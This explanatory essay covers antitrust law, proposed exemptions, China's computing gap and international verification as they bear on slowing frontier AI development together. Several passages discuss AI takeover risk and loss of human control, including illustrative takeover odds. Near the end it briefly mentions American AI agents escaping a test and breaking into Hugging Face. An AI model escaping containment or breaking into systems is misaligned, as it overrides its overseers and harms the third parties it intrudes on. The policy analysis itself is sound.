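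The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main American antitrust law. Its first section bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone's trade, so the courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints.

Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are normally illegal *per se*, which means that courts won't consider any justification for them. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", by weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. An agreement to delay new models could look like a limit on output. A company that violates antitrust law can be fined $100 million or more, its executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses.

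Safety is a poor defence even under the rule of reason, because of the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients couldn't compare prices. The society argued that if engineers competed on price, they would cut corners, and bridges and buildings would become dangerous.

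This is essentially the race-to-the-bottom argument, and the Court rejected it. It held that under the rule of reason, courts may consider only how an agreement affects competition. They may not consider whether competition is good for a particular industry, because Congress has already decided that it is. The justices added that making exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal" of the Act. Companies that think competition is making their industry dangerous have to take that argument to Congress.

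Developers can still cooperate in many ways under the ruling. They can set technical standards together if the process is fair, and many kinds of information-sharing about risks are probably legal. They can also jointly ask the government for regulation, since the courts protect lobbying even by competitors. If Congress limited the speed of AI development, that limit would not be an agreement between competitors.

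Legal risk weakens a promise between rivals. If the chance of being sued lowers each developer's payoff by 1 in every month that both keep the promise, being careful together is worth 5 instead of 6, and the d needed to sustain the promise rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the risk lowers the payoff by 2, they earn no more from the promise than from racing, so they have no reason to make it.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

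On 18 September 2026, six days after the leaders of the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued all four companies. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming people who pay for it.

The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement. Companies are generally free to watch each other and behave alike, and the leaders made their statements in public, partly as requests for government action. But an agreement doesn't have to be written down, and a court may treat public signals between competitors as evidence of one.

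The distinction is awkward for developers because the promise in the repeated game doesn't require an agreement either. Each company could be careful, watch its rivals and respond to what it sees. That would probably be legal but hard to sustain, because the companies would have to guess what level of care the others expected and couldn't discuss whether a suspected breach was a misunderstanding.

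Amodei had already written that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News. Both can be right, because a company needs no exemption to test its own models for longer or give evaluators access to them, but it may well need one to agree with its competitors on how fast to develop AI.

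### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill on 23 July that would provide such an exemption. The announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), emphasised Chinese espionage, but the bill itself, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is much broader.

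It would let companies share information and help each other with certain AI security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI to reduce those risks. Before carrying out such an agreement, they would have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they were worried about and what they planned to restrict, but they would not need its approval.

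The bill covers six risks:

- theft, copying or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or switch off an AI system
- AI improving itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these
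- break-ins that create such a risk or that benefit one of the four countries

These cover most of the reasons Amodei and OpenAI give for pacing. They don't cover job losses, so the bill wouldn't help an agreement to slow down in order to protect employment.

To get this protection, companies that are sued have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, and that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did served any other purpose. This could be hard to prove, because a joint slowdown appeals to developers by sparing them the commercial cost of slowing down alone. Amodei recommends coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a plaintiff could cite that phrase as evidence of a commercial purpose.

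The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a delay, even an honest one, by showing that it was likely to increase the covered risks overall. Those risks include hostile AI development by China, so an administration that thought a slowdown would mainly help China could use the bill to try to prevent it.

The sponsors' summary, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization as still illegal. In the bill, that list applies only to the part about sharing information and assistance, not to the part about joint delays. An agreement to fix prices would still fail the exclusive-purpose test. But an agreement to withhold models from some customers, for example, might look like both a boycott and a safety measure, and the companies could argue that the bill protected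 it.

The companies' notices to the Justice Department would also be secret. The Department could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction. The public could not obtain them under freedom of information law, so customers might not know that the developers had agreed to hold a model back.

The bill doesn't require developers to keep their agreements, but it could help indirectly. Courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that break antitrust law, so if the bill made an agreement lawful, developers could probably include enforceable damages for a breach. In the worked game, a contract that made a hasty developer pay more than 3 for each month of haste would keep both developers careful even if neither cared about the future, provided someone could prove the breach.

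Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse with the others on 3 January. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also tried to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill.

### Exemption or guidance?

An article in Just Security makes the fullest case for the bill. It was written by people who helped develop the proposal, so it isn't neutral, but it offers evidence that antitrust law already discourages cooperation. Employees of leading developers say that company lawyers are a central reason the companies don't work together more on security. Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). He said antitrust concerns had kept them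 from discussing how to counter it.

The article also gives a realistic example of a useful delay. A recent executive order asks developers to let the government examine new frontier models for 30 days before release. Several developers might be willing to allow 90 days, but only if their rivals did too. They could solve this problem by agreeing to allow 90 days, but that kind of agreement might be illegal.

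The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts in November, and most don't want an exemption from antitrust law. The most common view in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) is that existing law can handle genuine safety cooperation, but that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Companies can already request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned of a "long history" of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another wanted binding regulation instead, arguing that developers have shown they lack the incentives to keep frontier AI safe.

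Agencies can withdraw guidance if it turns out badly, whereas an outdated law may stay in force for decades. But a business review can take months, and a letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop subscribers from suing. In cybersecurity, a helpful precedent, the agencies announced in 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about threats, but Congress still found it necessary to pass an exemption the next year.

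The best answer probably depends on what the developers want to do. Guidance may be enough for sharing information about dangerous model behaviour, which most antitrust lawyers would defend anyway. But it is a weak basis for a joint slowdown, because an agency can't overrule the Supreme Court. One of the Chamber's experts cited the *Professional Engineers* ruling to make this point, and objected to agencies weighing lost competition against safety at all. For a slowdown, that leaves an exemption or a limit imposed by the government.

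Others doubt that the developers are sincere. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (reported by Berkowitz). This test is unfair, because a sincere company might also refuse to slow down alone. But critics can reasonably ask why the companies need an exemption for steps they could take separately. OpenAI's pause in September suggests that there are some steps of this kind.

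Past cooperation between competitors gives good reason to be suspicious of shared safety commitments. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to hold back equipment that would reduce exhaust pollution. The carmakers had presented their work as cooperative research on a public problem. They settled without admitting guilt and agreed to stop. AI developers that can agree on a minimum level of safety can similarly agree not to exceed it, so that none has to worry about a more careful rival making it look bad.

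In a very similar case in 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement. The European Union has its own antitrust law, so an exemption from Congress would not protect American developers there.

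## Rivals in other countries

In the worked game, a developer that needs a licence gets a payoff of 1, while an unlicensed rival that rushes gets 8. Critics of national rules fear the same result for a whole country, because the rules would slow the companies that obey them and let those that don't take the lead. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he couldn't see how anyone would persuade them to stop.

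In practice, this argument is about China. Its strength depends on how close Chinese developers are to American ones, how much they rely on copying American models, and whether rules would drive American developers abroad.

### China's computing gap

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks the industry, estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). They put Horinger's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

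China also makes far fewer AI chips. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. One of its main constraints is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

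Two estimates place Chinese models less than a year behind American ones. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months. In October, researchers at DeepSeek put it at about three to six months, according to Parekh's summary of a report in The Information.

Chinese developers have eased their shortage of chips by using American ones, some smuggled into China and others rented in data centres abroad. Moonshot, one of China's leading developers, rented most of the Nvidia chips it used, and they were vital to training its Kimi K3 model. On 19 November the US began requiring licences when data centres in five countries, including Malaysia and Indonesia, host advanced chips for Chinese users. If the rule works, the shortage will hold Chinese developers back more than it has so far.

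### How much does China copy?

Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, because training on a stronger model's answers is much cheaper than learning to produce such answers from scratch. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

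People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US models. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The DeepSeek researchers' estimate supports a position in between. They thought the gap could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible. That would set Chinese developers back by three to six months but still leave them less than a year behind.

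If Chinese companies depend on copying American ones, slowing American companies would slow them too, because they would have weaker models to distil and fewer new methods to steal. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the US stopped completely, China would need about a year to catch up.

Suppose the US has a six-month lead and stops. A rival that needed no help from US work would catch up in six months. If China would need twelve months, its developers can manage only about half their present speed on their own. If the US instead slowed to half speed, the rival that needed no help would catch up in a year, but one that could manage only half speed would get no closer. In practice, the slower rival would gain some ground, because it could still copy what the US produced. The estimate that China would need twelve months is a rough guess by people who favour slowing down.

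### Would developers move abroad?

Frontier developers cannot move abroad as easily as most software companies because they need enormous data centres. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the US, more than 24 in China and about 31 in the other regions they track. These figures cover data centres of every kind, but they suggest that a developer leaving the US would struggle to replace the capacity it had there.

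A law could apply to a developer's American data centres even if the developer moved only its headquarters abroad. Rules can also apply to anyone who sells in a country, as the EU's do, so a developer would escape them only by giving up its customers there.

Moonshot's experience shows that companies will move computing abroad when they have enough reason to. But the country that controls the chips can restrict access to them abroad too, since Moonshot has dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Over a decade, strict rules might still lead companies to build new data centres elsewhere.

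### Can a country spend its lead on safety?

Some rules would shorten a lead very little. If American developers all had to monitor everything as OpenAI does, using 20% more computing power, and progress depended only on computing power, they would move at five-sixths of full speed. A Chinese rival six months behind, moving at full speed, would need three years to catch up. A 30-day review before each release would shorten the lead by a month in total, however many models were reviewed, because developers could work on the next model while they waited.

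A longer slowdown, such as the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research, is a bigger gamble. In an illustration from AI Futures Project, AI has a 75% chance of irreversibly taking over if development goes at full speed, and about a 40% chance if the US uses its lead carefully but stays ahead of China. The figures are invented, and 40% would still be an appalling risk. If China came close to overtaking, the US could speed up again.

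Racing might not preserve America's lead over China. American developers can't yet reliably keep out hackers working for a foreign state. If China could steal every new model a month after an American company trained it, the lead would be one month however fast the company developed new models. Developers that slowed down and improved their security might end up further ahead.

But a country can use up its lead only once, and nobody knows exactly how long that lead is. If China can progress at half speed on its own, it would need 16 months to close an eight-month gap and six months to close a three-month gap. A nine-month halt would therefore be safe if the lead is eight months but a serious mistake if it is three.

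To speed up again in time, the US would also need to know what Chinese companies have built but not released. If it noticed their progress late, it would have to race when the models were most dangerous. The pause might even encourage China to try harder, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a country that is behind sees the leader's caution as its chance to overtake.

None of this helps a single American company, because its closest rivals are also American. OpenAI can't use a six-month lead over China to work on safety if Anthropic would overtake it within weeks. American developers can use the national lead only if a rule or agreement binds all of them, so foreign rivals are a weaker argument against national rules than against one company acting alone.

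### What states could agree on

The AI Futures Project thinks that domestic rules could gain about a year of time at most, while an international agreement could gain several years or even decades. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues against leaving authoritarian governments out, because an engineered disease or an AI system that escaped control would not stop at the democracies' borders. The third step of Amodei's plan is to seek agreements with those governments. ABC News describes three such agreements, which he considers progressively harder to reach.

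| Agreement | What each side would have to check | How it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban narrow, dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Whether the other side's models help people do this | Test the models that the public can use |
| Test models before release | Whether the tests were thorough and covered the model actually released | Shared methods, observers and digital fingerprints of model weights |
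| Limit how fast AI can improve itself | How much computing power the other side has and what it does with it | Chip records, satellites and inspectors inside data centres |

#### Banning narrow uses

A ban on helping people make biological weapons should be the easiest for two rival governments to agree on, because neither wants terrorists to have them. A country gains very little by cheating, so the ban needs little enforcement. A ban on what governments do in secret would be much harder to check. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

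#### Common testing

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so American experts can already test these without permission. Testing a model before its release requires cooperation. Each government could test its own companies' models by an agreed method while foreign observers watched. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights, would then show whether the company had released the same model that the government tested.

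Governments may resist tests of whether a model can break into power grids, because a good test would show rival countries how well the model can do this. Such tests would also miss models used only internally, as would requiring a licence to release a model.

#### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would cause a country to lose little strategic advantage. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. Each government would first need to know how many chips the other had. It could start with the records of the few companies that make the chips, then look for the data centres.

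Cottier and Bye's work on Horinger shows how much outsiders can learn from satellite photographs. They identified the cooling equipment on each roof, estimated how much heat it could remove, and worked out how much power the computers inside could use. Blurred fan blades suggested which buildings were running. They used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were there.

Photographs can't show what the chips are doing. AI Futures Project suggests network taps, which measure the data moving through a data centre. Thousands of chips training a model together must exchange data constantly, so the traffic could help inspectors distinguish training from serving customers. But AI agents doing research mostly answer prompts, as a customer's chatbot does, so inspectors would also have to know who was using the models and what for.

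They would also have to find undeclared data centres. Suppose each side has a million declared chips and may use 5% of them for AI research. A hidden site with 50,000 chips, fewer than half as many as Horinger has, would double a country's research. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, so outsiders could easily miss a site of this size.

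### What arms control suggests

Verification has worked between countries that distrusted each other. The blog Continuations proposes copying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries declare their nuclear sites and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the declarations. For AI, countries would declare their largest data centres. The treaty has lasted more than fifty years, but checking only declared sites can miss secret work elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to build a bomb while passing inspections at its declared sites.

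Anthropic has warned that earlier verification systems took decades to build and that AI doesn't leave that much time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The most elaborate systems did take decades, but a simple cap can be quicker. The US and the Soviet Union negotiated their first limits on missile launchers, signed in 1972, in two and a half years and relied on satellites instead of inspectors to check them.

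But the 1972 agreement didn't limit warheads, and their number rose as both countries fitted more of them to each missile. A limit on chips could fail in the same way, because better methods let developers get more from the same chips each year. An agreement could also leave both sides with large stocks of unused chips, which would allow a very fast race if the agreement collapsed. So a speed limit would need regular revision as well as inspectors.

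### The US, China and the United Nations

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out controls on chip exports. During President Xi Jinping's state visit later that week, the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The next exchange is due in November. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text.

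The channel could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, though it doesn't require either country to be more careful. If American AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have taken it for a deliberate attack. A quick call could have corrected the mistake, but only if the Americans already knew what had happened, and OpenAI took over a week to find out.

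In October the US and Chinese governments were discussing whether to make AI cooperation an outcome of their leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can't compel any country to take part, and his term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. Neither the US nor China signed the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration on AI safety that six countries made that month.

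The US government has mostly treated competition with China as a reason not to slow down. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026)). Xi's statement doesn't commit China to anything specific, and neither government has publicly accepted a limit on how fast its companies develop AI.

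The US government has been more willing to slow Chinese companies than American ones. Amodei supports both talks with China and strict export controls, which would preserve the lead he wants to use for safety work. The US could also bargain with the controls, but their value in a negotiation may be falling. Nvidia stopped selling to China in November, and the Chinese government has been blocking imports of Nvidia's chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones. The more China relies on its own chips, the less the US can offer it in exchange for a limit, and the harder it will be to use American sales records to count China's chips.
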